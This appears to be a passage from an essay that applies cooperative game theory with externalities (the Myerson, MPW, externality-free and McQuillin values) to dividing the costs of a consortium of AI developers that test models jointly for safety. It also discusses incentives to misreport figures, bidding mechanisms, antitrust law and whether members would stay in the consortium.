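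If A instead has the 1 million only when B and C are apart, Myerson's value gives A nothing and the other two half a million each. De Clippel and Serrano's limits for A are a third and two thirds of a million in both situations. The carrier axiom also requires more than giving outsiders nothing, since *A Null-Player Axiom for the Myerson Value in Partition Function form Games* proves that a null player axiom based on carriers, combined with linearity, symmetry and efficiency, does not single out Myerson's value.

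### An objection with 101 players

De Clippel and Serrano use an extreme example against the MPW value. Translated into developers and dollars, it supposes that 101 developers together are worth 101 million dollars, and that A alone is also worth 101 million if all the others test separately. Every other entry in the table is zero. The externality-free value gives A 2 million dollars and each of the others 990,000, while the MPW value gives everybody almost exactly 1 million. De Clippel and Serrano find this nearly equal split counterintuitive, because A is the only developer with anything to gain alone and would have to bribe the others not to cooperate.

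The best reply is that A's position is nearly worthless. Any of the 4,950 pairs among the other 100 developers could ruin it by working together. If departing developers link up at random, as the MPW value assumes, the chance that all 100 stay apart is one in 100 factorial (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100), so a claim that depends on this happening deserves almost no credit.

The example also works in reverse. If A has its 101 million dollars only when the other 100 developers form a single group, the game is just as lopsided, but now the externality-free value divides the money equally and the MPW value gives A slightly more than an equal share, 1.01 million. The objection therefore depends on which grouping of outsiders we think likely. De Clippel and Serrano's objection is reasonable if joint testing is so troublesome that developers normally work alone. If most of the 100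 already belong to one consortium, the reverse example is more relevant, and neither value gives A much for its strong position.

### A potential for games with externalities

Casajus and colleagues derive the MPW value in a different way. Hart and Mas-Colell had shown that every game without externalities has a number, called its potential, that falls by a player's Shapley value when that player is removed. The potential equals the average total worth of the groups that form when all the players are seated at random by the Chinese restaurant process. Casajus and colleagues extend this calculation to games with externalities.

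With three developers, the partition that groups all of them together has probability 1/3, and each of the other four partitions has probability 1/6. In case 1, the total worth is 24 million dollars if all three are together, 12 million if only A and B are, 13 million if only A and C are, 23 million if only B and C are, and zero if all are separate. The potential is the average of these totals weighted by their probabilities, which is 16 million dollars.

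To find the MPW payoffs, we next remove each developer in turn. A removed developer can still affect what the others are worth, because it is equally likely to stay alone or to join any player outside the coalition we are valuing. Removing A leaves B and C, who have 14 million dollars together and nothing apart, for an average of 7 million. A therefore receives 16 minus 7, or 9 million. Removing B leaves A and C, who have 13 million together. If they are apart, A has 9 million when B joins C, which happens half the time, so A has 4.5 million on average. The potential without B is the average of 13 million and 4.5 million, or 8.75 million, so B receives 7.25 million. The same calculation gives C 7.75 million.

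With four or more players, ways of seating them other than the Chinese restaurant process also reproduce the potential of every ordinary game. Casajus and colleagues prove that only the Chinese restaurant process leads to a rule that gives dummy players nothing, and that requiring monotonicity instead also singles it out. With three players, reproducing the ordinary potential already fixes the probabilities.

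This is elegant, but a developer has little reason to care whether its payoff comes from a potential. The construction also has an odd side effect. Suppose B and C are worth 1 million dollars together, each is also worth 1 million when they are apart unless D has joined the other, and A makes no difference to anyone. After we remove D, C is worth half a million when grouped with A, but a third of a million when A is grouped with B, because D is more likely to join a larger group. A now seems to add a sixth of a million to C. A's payoff is still zero because its other contributions cancel this one, but a member reading the intermediate figures might want an explanation.

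### Balanced contributions and what it means to withdraw

In November 2025, Casajus and colleagues gave the MPW value a basis closer to everyday ideas of fairness. They use balanced contributions, an axiom that Myerson proposed for ordinary games in 1980. It requires that A lose as much from B's withdrawal as B loses from A's. If B threatens to leave unless it gets more, A can answer that its own departure would hurt B just as much. In ordinary games, this axiom and efficiency alone determine the Shapley value.

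With externalities, we have to know where a developer goes when it withdraws. Casajus and colleagues let it drift in the same way as when they calculate the potential. In case 1, if B withdraws, A can count on 4.5 million dollars without C, and C on nothing without A. Together they have 13 million. They share the gain from cooperating equally, so A receives 8.75 million and C 4.25 million. If C withdraws, A receives 8.25 million and B 3.75 million. If A withdraws, B and C receive 7 million each. Equal losses then require

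$$\varphi_A-8.75=\varphi_B-7,\qquad \varphi_A-8.25=\varphi_C-7.$$

The payoffs add up to 24 million dollars, so they must be 9, 7.25 and 7.75 million, which are again the MPW payoffs. Casajus and colleagues prove that the MPW value is the only efficient rule that satisfies this version of the axiom for any number of players.

The same paper derives the MPW value from a consistency axiom. Suppose A accepts its payoff of 9 million dollars and leaves the negotiations, while its tests and staff remain available. B and C divide the other 15 million. In one version of the axiom, A is equally likely to work with B or with C if those two fail to agree, and whoever gets A's help must pay A its 9 million. Without an agreement, B could therefore expect 1.5 million and C 2 million. They split the remaining 11.5 million equally, so B gets 7.25 million and C gets 7.75 million, the same as before. A consortium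 with a consistent rule can therefore settle with one member at a time, and nobody gains by settling early or late.

Five months later, Huettner (2026) used the balanced contributions axiom to derive a different value in *Balanced Contributions in Networks and Games with Externalities*. In Huettner's model, a group of players can cooperate only if its links connect all its members. A player that withdraws cuts all its links and stands alone. When every pair of players has a link, this version of the axiom, together with efficiency within each connected group, gives the externality-free value.

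Case 1 shows the difference. If B withdraws and stays alone, A can no longer count on a spillover if it fails to agree with C, so A and C split their 13 million dollars equally. If C withdraws, A and B split 12 million equally. The equations become $\varphi_A-6.5=\varphi_B-7$ and $\varphi_A-6=\varphi_C-7$, which give payoffs of 7.5 million for A, 8 million for B and 8.5 million for C.

Huettner also considers an axiom called fairness, under which two players must lose equally when they cut only the link between them. When every pair has a link, this axiom leads to Myerson's value of 1977. Ending one agreement cuts one link but usually leaves the group connected, since A and B can still cooperate through C. A player drops out only after a second agreement ends, and the other two are then still together, which is why A's spillover gets so much weight.

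| What a withdrawing developer does | Value | A, B and C pay in case 1 (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Ends one agreement and keeps the others | Myerson | −1.5, 7, 6.5 |
| Ends every agreement and stays alone | Externality-free | 4.5, 4, 3.5 |
| Stays alone or links with an outsider at random | MPW | 3, 4.75, 4.25 |

Each row applies the same principle, that two members should lose equally if they separate, but A's bill varies by 6 million dollars because separating means something different in each row. The outcome of bargaining also depends on what happens after a separation. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, a proposer whose offer fails may have to leave. De Clippel and Serrano note that this procedure leads to the externality-free value if that proposer stays alone, and that other rules for rejected proposers would lead to other values.

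Ending one agreement at a time is a fair description of industries that cooperate through separate deals, such as the exchange of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic. It does not fit a consortium with a single contract and a shared test suite, where a developer that leaves loses access to everyone's work at once. Huettner's complete withdrawal fits such a consortium better, because when one member leaves, all the others are still inside and the departing member has no outsider to link up with.

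After B has left, A and C have to divide what remains, and the division depends on what each could expect if their talks also failed. Huettner's version keeps B isolated even then, but in case 1, C would surely contact B right away. If B returns to C with probability $w$, the equations for balanced contributions give A a payoff of $7.5+3w$ million, the same formula as in the story of developers leaving a room. The MPW value sets $w$ at one half, which is too low for case 1.

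Withdrawal therefore most realistically means that a developer stays alone while the consortium lasts but can find new partners if it breaks up. With three developers, A's share is then about 1.5 million dollars in case 1 and about 5.5 million in case 3. Permanent isolation is the right assumption only when something other than the division of costs keeps a developer out, such as a law against sharing biological weapons test results or a parent company's ban on all joint work.

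## Turning payoffs into invoices, and where the numbers would come from

All of these values divide the worth of the grand coalition, but no bank account ever holds that sum. Each developer receives its own benefits directly, and the consortium handles only the bill. Its invoices are therefore the cost shares from the earlier tables:

$$\text{invoice}_i=b_i-\varphi_i,$$

where $b_i$ is developer $i$'s gross benefit when everyone tests together and $\varphi_i$ is its payoff. The invoices add up to the bill because the payoffs add up to the benefits minus the bill.

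Members may contribute staff time toward their share, as they do at MLCommons, and the consortium then has to deduct the value of that work from their invoices. Suppose C's engineers build tests worth 5 million dollars. Under the MPW value in case 1, C's cost share is 4.25 million, so C gets 0.75 million back. A pays 3 million and B pays 4.75 million, which together cover C's refund and the remaining 7 million of the bill.

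Two developers with similar payoffs can receive very different invoices. Suppose A's model is so limited that full testing is worth only 6 million dollars to A, while B and C gain 15 million each and every coalition's worth stays the same. A's externality-free payoff is still 7.5 million, so the consortium pays A 1.5 million, while B pays 7 million and C pays 6.5 million. Paying A could be reasonable if A employs the only biologists who can run one of the tests.

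### When a spillover makes the invoice negative

A large spillover has a similar effect. Let $s$ be what A gains in case 1, in millions of dollars, when B and C test together without it, and let $w$ again be the weight on B and C being together when A is alone. A's invoice is then

$$4.5-\frac{ws}{3}.$$

A's invoice turns negative, meaning the others pay A to join, when $s$ exceeds 13.5 under McQuillin's value or 27 under the MPW value. It never turns negative under the externality-free value.

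Neither figure is plausible in this example. The grand coalition has the highest total only while $s$ is at most 10, and at that limit A still owes 1.17 million under McQuillin and 2.83 million under MPW. A spillover of 13.5 million would also exceed the 12 million that A gains before costs as a full member, so B and C's published findings would have to be worth more to A than tests of its own model. If a spillover alone produced a negative invoice here, the most likely explanations would be that someone had exaggerated the spillover or that the group would do better without A.

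A developer may lack the cash to pay a positive invoice, because much of its benefit may come from avoided accidents, which bring in no money. A small company could avoid 12 million dollars in losses and still be unable to pay an invoice for 4 million.

### Credit

Some benefits of a consortium are not monetary. Members can get authorship credit on its reports, and they may gain a reputation for care or a regulator's recognition of their tests. The consortium can still include these benefits in its invoices by putting a dollar value on them. If C would have paid 2 million dollars for the recognition it gains, the consortium can count 2 million in C's gross benefit, and C can keep the recognition and compensate the others in cash.

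The members cannot divide the credit itself in the same way, because B cannot transfer a third of its reputation to A. If A paid to appear as lead author of tests that C had run, the report would mislead any regulator who relied on it. At most, the members could convert their payoffs into percentages and use these as weights, for example when deciding the order of authors or the number of committee seats.

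Even as weights, the payoffs can give odd results. In case 1, A's weight is 31 percent under the externality-free value and 44 percent under McQuillin's. Under McQuillin's value, A's name would come first on the report because A could have done well without taking part, although B and C have the skills to find the most important flaws. An outside option is a poor reason for authorship, even if it may be a good reason for a lower invoice. If a consortium uses one of these values to assign credit, the externality-free value is the most suitable.

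Weights also lose much of what made the Shapley value attractive. Efficiency requires the payoffs to add up to a fixed sum, but credit has no fixed sum, since adding a third author to a report need not take a third of the credit from the first two. If one developer receives too little credit, the others cannot make up the shortfall by transferring some of theirs. A negative payoff in money is a payment, but it has no equivalent in authorship. A regulator's approval often cannot be divided, so weights cannot be applied to it. The proofs that only one rule satisfies the axioms concern amounts that add up to the worth of the grand coalition, so they give no reason to prefer these percentages to a plain record of who wrote and ran each test.

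### How many numbers the table needs

Even for the part that is money, somebody has to fill in the table. With $n$ developers, the characteristic function has $2^n-1$ entries, one for each coalition. For the partition function, let $\text{Bell}(n)$ be the number of ways to divide $n$ players into coalitions. Each entry in the table is one coalition within one of these partitions. If an extra player turns up, it can join any coalition in any partition, or it can stay alone. The number of partitions of $n+1$ players is therefore the number of entries plus $\text{Bell}(n)$, and the table has

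$$\text{Bell}(n+1)-\text{Bell}(n)$$

entries. For six developers, the number that signed the White House accord, this is 877 minus 203, or 674, against 63 for the characteristic function.

Nearly all of these entries describe groupings that nobody has seen. If the six test separately one year and all join a consortium the next, their records fill six entries from the first year and one from the second. The other 667 are guesses, and even the seven recorded figures come from different years and different models. Assuming that only one consortium can form reduces the table to 219 entries, still far more than anyone could observe.

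The externality-free value and McQuillin's value each need only 63 of the 674 entries. The MPW value uses all 674, so collecting the figures for it takes much more work.

Economists who apply these values usually build a model with fairly few inputs and calculate the entries from it. Macho-Stadler and colleagues mention a study of the Norwegian spring-spawning herring, in which Liu, Lindroos and Sandal used the externality-free value to divide the gains from cooperation between Norway, Russia and the other fishing countries. They calculated those gains with a model in which the catch depends on the density of the fish. A model of safety testing could start from the price of each test suite, each developer's benefit from being tested and the fraction of any finding that helps outsiders.

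The benefit is the least reliable of these inputs. A fishery has records of catches and prices, but a safety test's value comes mostly from the accidents it prevents. If an accident would cost a developer 1 billion dollars and joint testing makes it 1.2 percentage points less likely, the benefit is 12 million dollars. If the true reduction is 0.7 points, the benefit is 7 million. Few experts could tell those two reductions apart, yet the 5 million dollar difference is more than A's whole invoice in case 1 under any of the five sets of weights.

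### Estimating the payoffs by sampling

Once the table exists, calculating the payoffs is comparatively easy. For large groups, Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge offer a shortcut in *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games*, the first algorithm for approximating extensions of the Shapley value to games with externalities. It relies on the story in which players leave a room one at a time, and it repeats four steps:

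1. Draw an order of leaving at random.
2. Draw the groups that form outside, with the probabilities that the chosen weights give for that order.
3. Starting from those groups, bring the players back into the room one at a time, beginning with the last to leave.
4. Look up the worth of the group in the room before and after each return, and credit the difference to the player who has just come back.

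A player's estimated payoff is its average credit over the repetitions. The second step is trivial for the externality-free value and McQuillin's, since each allows only one grouping. For the MPW value, the computer shuffles the players and reads the groups off the shuffle. If A and B have swapped places and C has not moved, A and B form a group and C is alone.

To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with 99 percent certainty, the number of samples has to be at least

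$$\left(\frac{2.57\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the player's contributions and cannot exceed half the gap between the largest and the smallest. In case 1, no contribution is below zero or above 14 million dollars, so $\sigma$ is at most 7 million. About 32,000 samples would therefore be enough to put every payoff within 100,000 dollars of the truth, with that certainty for each one.

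Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge tested the method on randomly generated games, using a desktop computer. With 12 players, the exact calculation took more than 37 seconds, while 65,000 samples took 1.47 seconds and produced a maximum error of 0.018. With 15 players, they estimated that the exact calculation would take almost four hours, while sampling took less than seven seconds, with an error guaranteed to be at most 0.1. In one of their two sets of games, each coalition was worth about one unit per member, so an error of 0.1 is roughly a tenth of an average payoff. Sampling was faster only with 11 or more players, which is more than most plausible consortia would have.

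These trials ran quickly because a random number generator supplied the worths. In a real consortium, experts would have to estimate each one, and taking more samples would not correct a bad estimate. The members also could not save much effort by asking for only the worths that a small sample uses, because with 20 samples and the same range of contributions as in case 1, the guaranteed bound on the error is about 4 million dollars, roughly the size of an invoice. Halving that bound would take four times as many samples.

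### Who would report the figures

The developers that will receive the invoices employ the people best placed to make these estimates. In case 1, for each extra million dollars of spillover A claims, its invoice falls by $0.33 million under McQuillin's value and $0.17 million under the MPW value, and does not change under the externality-free value. B and C cover any reduction between them. As long as A is a member, nobody can check the claim, because B and C never test without A. In case 3, A has a reason to hide its loss from exclusion, and B and C have a reason to exaggerate it.

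The externality-free value moves this temptation to a different claim. All three values give A's worth alone a weight of one third in its payoff, but they take that worth from different situations. Under the externality-free value, A gains 0.33 million for each extra million it claims it could earn when all three developers test separately, whereas the same claim gains it nothing under McQuillin's value. This claim is easier to check, though, because if the developers tested separately before they formed the consortium, the others can ask to see A's old accounts.

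A has an even stronger incentive to understate what it gains as a member. If it hides 1 million dollars of a benefit that arises only when all three test together, the worth of the grand coalition falls by 1 million and each payoff falls by 0.33 million. A's invoice falls by 0.67 million, and B and C each pay 0.33 million more, whatever the weights. Hiding a benefit that A would have in any coalition doesn't change its invoice, because its payoff falls by as much as its reported benefit. The consortium therefore has to be most suspicious of reports about benefits that depend on everyone taking part, which are also the benefits that justify including all three.

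If all three developers add 6 million dollars to the spillover they claim, the exaggerations cancel out and the invoices stay the same, for the same reason that the weights make no difference in case 2. But if A and B each add 6 million and C reports honestly, C pays 2 million more under McQuillin's value, and A and B save 1 million each.

### Bidding instead of reporting

Game theorists have looked for procedures that lead to the right payoffs even when the planner who sets the rules does not know the worths. Macho-Stadler and colleagues describe one family, bidding mechanisms, in which players bid for the right to propose a division. Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein devised the original version in 2001 for games without externalities. Each player offers a payment to each of the others. The player whose offers most exceed the offers made to it becomes the proposer, pays its bids and proposes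 a division. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves and the others start again.

Case 1 shows how the bidding works if a rejected proposer must test alone. Suppose A wins the bidding. If B or C refused A's proposal, B and C would share 14 million dollars and expect 7 million each, so A has to offer them that much and can keep 10 million. A also pays its winning bids of 1 million to B and 1.5 million to C. B therefore ends up with 8 million, C with 8.5 million and A with 7.5 million, which are the externality-free payoffs. The outcome would be the same if B or C won.

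The outcome depends on A preferring the 10 million dollars from a successful proposal to the 9 million spillover it would get after a rejection. If the spillover were above 10 million, A would deliberately make an offer the others would refuse.

Ju and Wettstein have designed a bidding mechanism for the externality-free value. For values that average each coalition's worths, such as the MPW value, Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein added a stage in which the players form coalitions. They needed one mechanism for positive externalities and another for negative ones. A planner who uses them must know the sign of the externalities but not their size. The sign is hard to determine for a safety-testing consortium, because joint testing might help A through published findings and hurt it through a joint certificate. If the externalities are positive for some developers and negative for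 others, neither mechanism fits.

The players need to know much more than the planner. A needs to know what B and C are worth as a pair to choose its bids, and B and C need the same figure to judge A's proposal. Suppose B mistakenly thinks that it and C would have 16 million dollars without A. B then expects 8 million and refuses an offer of 7 million. B and C get only the 14 million they could have had anyway, and A gets 9 million instead of 10 million. Bidding gives the developers a reason to act on what they know, but it doesn't help them find out the worth of a group that has never existed.

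The deadline bargaining game of McQuillin and Robert Sugden leads to McQuillin's value when externalities are negative. Players meet in pairs over a fixed number of periods, and in the last period each player who is still active receives the worth of the coalition it represents. The outcome again depends on what the players expect these worths to be. Macho-Stadler and colleagues point out that such bargaining procedures also assume that the players keep their promises to pay or that somebody can enforce them.

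### What rivals may tell each other

To bid in this way, developers would need to know a great deal about each other's business. A's gross benefit depends on its expected sales and release dates. Its loss when B and C issue a joint certificate depends on how many customers it expects to lose and the profit from each. Competition law discourages rivals from exchanging such figures, whatever their purpose.

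In the United States, the main provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts typically condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, without first examining their effects. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Joint testing on its own would probably fall under the rule of reason, but Felstead lists sharing competitively sensitive information as a separate concern. If members exchanged sales forecasts to divide a testing bill, a plaintiff could cite the exchange as evidence that they had also coordinated their prices or releases.

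There is little official guidance. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. On 23 February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into new ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The FTC asked for comments on information and data sharing, among other topics.

Companies have responded to the antitrust uncertainty by sharing little information with each other. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, about distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's. He said the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify foreign companies that do this, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article comes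 from people who worked on a bill to relax the law and so have reason to stress the problem, but Meserole's account is direct evidence of how the Forum's lawyers see it. If members hesitate to discuss a shared threat, they are unlikely to show each other their sales forecasts.

The U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), was introduced on 23 July, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance, including staff and software, to test for serious dangers such as AI help with biological weapons. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for that purpose, and they would need internal controls on how they used what they received.

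The bill's exemption would protect most of the testing but not the calculation of the invoices, because it does not permit "exchanges of price or cost information". Existing law would still govern those exchanges. B and C would gain no new protection for telling A what it cost them to find a flaw in its model, though they could tell A about the flaw itself with more confidence than before.

A broader exemption would face opposition. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to AI development. A panel of antitrust experts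 considered, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but saw a use for official guidance, such as letters in which the Department of Justice reviews a specific plan.

One of the panel's contributors argued that agencies may not offset harm to competition with benefits of another kind, and cited the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. On that view, a consortium could not defend an exchange of sales forecasts by showing that it made models safer. It would have to show that the exchange led to something customers value in the market, such as cheaper or better products.

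Just Security notes that agency reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent security problem. A consortium that sends invoices once a year could wait that long, so a review letter would be more useful to it than to engineers who have just found a flaw. The letter would not stop private lawsuits, however. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The suit is about the pace of development, not testing, but it shows that customers are willing to sue over cooperation that the companies present as a matter of safety.

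The members could reduce the legal risk by giving their figures in confidence to an outside accountant, who would send each developer only its own invoice. With three members, though, a developer might still be able to work out another's claim from its own invoice. B's invoice in case 1 is $4+ws/6$ million dollars, so if B knows the formula and the rest of the table, it can infer from an invoice of 4.75 million under the MPW value that A has claimed a spillover of 9 million. In a larger group, each invoice would combine many claims and reveal less about any one of them. But confidentiality also makes exaggeration easier, because the developers that know enough about A's business to dispute its claim would never see it.

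## Whether developers would join and stay

The extended values divide the worth of the grand coalition, but their axioms don't ensure that developers will join it. In case 2 of the three-developer example, any pair's findings are worth 9 million dollars to the third developer. If all three join, the extended values give A 7.5 million, B 8 million and C 8.5 million, so each would gain more by staying out while the other two test.

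Changing the division cannot fix this, because the consortium would have to give each member at least 9 million dollars to keep everyone, or 27 million in all, and it has only 24 million.

### Choosing partners first

*Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities* (De Clippel and Serrano, 2008) splits cooperation into two stages. The players first choose whom to bargain with. Each group then uses a value to divide its worth, taking the other groups as given. In our example, a pair always splits its worth equally, because neither member would have anything if both tested alone. The table shows the resulting payoffs in millions of dollars, where $w$ is again the weight on B and C being together when A is alone.

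| Who tests together | Case 1: A, B, C receive | Case 2: A, B, C receive |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 7.5 + 3w, 8 − 1.5w, 8.5 − 1.5w | 7.5, 8, 8.5 |
| B and C | 9, 7, 7 | 9, 7, 7 |
| A and C | 6.5, 0, 6.5 | 6.5, 9, 6.5 |
| A and B | 6, 6, 0 | 6, 6, 9 |
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose the developers announce in turn which group they want, and a group forms only if all its members name it. In case 2, whoever speaks first chooses to be alone. The other two then pair up, since they would otherwise get nothing. Together, the three developers get between 21 and 23 million dollars, depending on who stays out, instead of 24 million. Without the spillovers, every developer would get more in the full consortium than in any other arrangement, so the externality alone causes the free riding.

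Case 1 turns out differently under the externality-free value. A stays out if it speaks first, but if B speaks first, B names the group of all three and can then no longer form a pair with C. A would get nothing by refusing, so it accepts its $7.5 million. This outcome requires that B cannot change its mind after A refuses.

Economists who follow Ronald Coase would expect the developers to do better than this, because people who can bargain freely have a reason to find the arrangement with the highest total and share the gain. De Clippel and Serrano reply that the developers have given up some of that freedom, because once they agree to divide the total according to a value, B and C cannot offer A a better deal to join.

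Freer bargaining may not bring everyone in either. In *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?*, Maskin (2016) uses the figures from case 2 and has the players arrive one at a time to negotiate. Suppose they arrive in the order A, B, C. If B turns down A's offer, the two compete for C. A would pay C up to 4 million dollars, which is the 13 million that A and C would get as a pair minus the 9 million that A gets if C joins B. By the same reasoning, B would pay up to 5 million, so B recruits C for 4 million and keeps 10 million.

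A must therefore offer B 10 million dollars to sign up. C would then want 9 million, because it could get that much by staying out while A and B test together. This would leave A with only 5 million, so A prefers to stay out and receive 9 million while B and C test together. Maskin reaches a similar result for the other five orders of arrival and concludes that we should not expect the grand coalition to form.

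Maskin argued that the grand coalition forms when externalities are absent or negative. De Clippel and Serrano later showed that this holds for three players but can fail with four. In their counterexample, which has no externalities, the four players could get 120 together but end up in two pairs worth 110 in total.

Renegotiation improves the prospects of a joint agreement. In *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, Gomes models parties who can rewrite their contracts over time and finds that they agree without delay when the grand coalition has the highest total. In case 2, B and C could sign first and then invite A, whose entry would raise the total from $23 million to $24 million. If A and the pair split the extra million equally, A would get $9.5 million and B and C about $7.25 million each.

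This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the consortium would abandon its rule to gain its third member, because A would pay 2.5 million dollars instead of 4.5 million. Second, B and C would each do better by leaving, so the first contract has to bind them, which gives every developer a reason to let the others sign first. In *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, Montero (2021) studies a procedure in which a randomly chosen player makes each proposal. The coalitions that form need not have the highest total, even if every merger benefits the parties to it.

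### Stable divisions under two beliefs

A division is in the core if no coalition could get more by leaving. With externalities, this depends on what the leavers expect everyone else to do. If they expect the others to split up and test separately, the payoffs $x_i$ are in the core when every coalition $S$ receives at least what it would have among single developers:

$$\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v\bigl(S,\{S\}\cup\{\{j\}:j\notin S\}\bigr).$$

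If they expect the others to stay together, the condition is

$$\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v\bigl(S,\{S,N\setminus S\}\bigr).$$

Chander calls the first set the gamma-core and the second the delta-core. In case 2, the payoffs of 7.5, 8 and 8.5 million dollars are in the gamma-core, because a developer that left would expect to get nothing. The delta-core is empty, since each developer would want at least 9 million.

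In case 1, only A can free ride, so there is enough money to keep everyone in the group. If B and C would go on testing without A, A must receive at least 9 million dollars and B and C together at least 14 million. A's payoff must therefore be between 9 and 10 million, so its invoice must be between 2 and 3 million.

Under the MPW value, no developer or group of developers would gain by leaving, but A's share of 9 million dollars is the minimum that keeps it in. The externality-free value gives A 7.5 million, so A would leave. McQuillin's value gives A 10.5 million, which leaves 13.5 million for B and C, so they would do better without A. If A instead expects B and C to split up after it leaves, the externality-free value is stable too, because A would get nothing by leaving.

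The MPW value passes with a spillover of 9 million dollars, but it would fail if the spillover were large enough. For a spillover of $s$ million, A's payoff is $7.5+ws/3$ million. A stays if this payoff is at least $s$ million, and B and C want to keep A if it is at most 10 million. The table shows the largest spillover that meets each condition.

| Value | w | A stays up to | B and C keep A up to |
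|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 0 | 7.5 | no limit |
| MPW | 0.5 | 9 | 15 |
| No named value | 0.75 | 10 | 10 |
| McQuillin | 1 | 11.25 | 7.5 |

A weight of 0.75 would keep all three developers together for any spillover up to 10 million dollars. Above that, their total is higher without A anyway. But this weight was found by working backwards from the answer, and it suits only this table of worths.

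The most realistic forecast is that B and C would carry on without A, which implies a weight close to 1. But with a weight of 1, A would receive more than B and C would accept. A adds 12 million dollars when it joins B alone and 13 million when it joins C alone, but only 10 million when it joins B and C together. The Shapley formula averages all of these contributions, so B and C would pay A extra for pairs that have no prospect of forming.

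The same thing can happen without any externality. De Clippel and Serrano give an example in which three players, A, B and C, get 18 together, while A and B get 16 as a pair, A and C get 14, and B and C get 12. The Shapley value gives C 5, although C adds only 2 to what A and B get as a pair. A and B receive 7 and 6 in the full group but 8 each as a pair, so they leave C out.

The two-stage test is slightly stricter than the core. In case 1, all three developers strictly prefer the full consortium only if $w$ is between 1/2 and 2/3. Above 2/3, B gets less than the 7 million dollars it would get in an equal split with C. Up to 5/6, however, C would lose by pairing with B, and B needs C's agreement to exclude A.

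No developer has a reason to leave in case 3, where exclusion costs A 3 million dollars. Under all five sets of weights, A receives at least 6.5 million and B and C together receive at least 16.5 million, and the division is stable under either belief. A consortium that harms outsiders is therefore easier to hold together than one that helps them.

### Whether the others would carry on

Kóczy, in *The Core of a Partition Function Game*, assumes that the remaining players respond rationally and settle on a stable outcome among themselves. By that reasoning, B and C should continue testing after A leaves, because they have 14 million dollars if they work together and nothing if they separate. De Clippel and Serrano likewise consider a threat by B and C to stop testing not credible.

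*Expectation formation rules and the core of partition function games*, by Bloch and van den Nouweland (2014), derives from axioms what leavers expect the others to do. If expectations must respond to how the others were grouped before the departure and also satisfy a consistency condition, only the projection rule remains, under which leavers expect the others to keep their existing groups. In a consortium that already includes everyone, leavers would therefore again expect the remaining members to stay together.

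Chander defends the opposite belief. In Chander's game, everyone starts alone and announces whether to stay alone or join the others. If everyone is still alone, the game starts again. In case 2, B gets $7 million in a pair with C but $8 million in the full consortium, so B might refuse to pair up in the hope that A will agree to join them both.

Whether B would wait depends on how long A holds out. If the figures are annual, B gives up $7 million for each year of waiting and gains $1 million a year once A has joined. B would recover the loss from a one-month wait within seven months of A joining, but the loss from a one-year wait would take seven years to recover. B's threat to wait is therefore believable in a short negotiation, but hardly believable after a developer has left for good.

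A developer may be unsure whether the others would stay together if it left. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove that an equal division among three identical players is stable if players who consider leaving think this is unlikely enough. In case 2, if the others would stay together with probability $p$, a developer that leaves expects $9p$ million dollars. When each developer receives 8 million, nobody leaves as long as $p$ is at most 8/9. Under the extended values, A receives only 7.5 million, so the limit is 5/6.

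Those limits are fairly generous, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos do not require the beliefs to be correct. If A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B and C would stop, A stays. Once any developer has left and the other two have carried on, the developers no longer hold the belief that kept them in the consortium.

Sometimes no arrangement is stable. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) considers players who expect no further reaction to their moves. In one of its three-player examples, whichever pair forms, one member leaves to join the player left outside, so the players could change partners forever.

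### When a smaller consortium would be better

Having every developer join is worth pursuing only if it produces the highest total value. Hafalir showed in *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities* (2007) that it may not, even when each merger along the way benefits the groups that merge.

In cases 1 and 2, leaving A out costs the group only 1 million dollars. A consortium of B and C would be better if including A added more than that in costs for meetings, legal review and secure data sharing, beyond any already in the 12 million dollar bill.

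Hafalir provides a condition that rules out the problem, a version of convexity, which roughly means that joining a larger group adds more than joining a smaller one. Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues (2021), in *On Convexity in Cooperative Games with Externalities*, restate it. For B and C in their pair and A and B in theirs, it requires

$$v(N)+v(\{B\})\ge v(\{A,B\})+v(\{B,C\}),$$

with B's worth alone taken when all three are separate. Our example fails, since 24 plus 0 is less than 12 plus 14. Counting every pair, the grand coalition would have to be worth 27 million dollars. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, because the full consortium already has the highest total at 24 million.

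Hafalir also proves that convexity ensures a non-empty core, for a suitable definition of the core. At 27 million dollars, case 2 has one stable division even if the others stay together, with 9 million for each developer.

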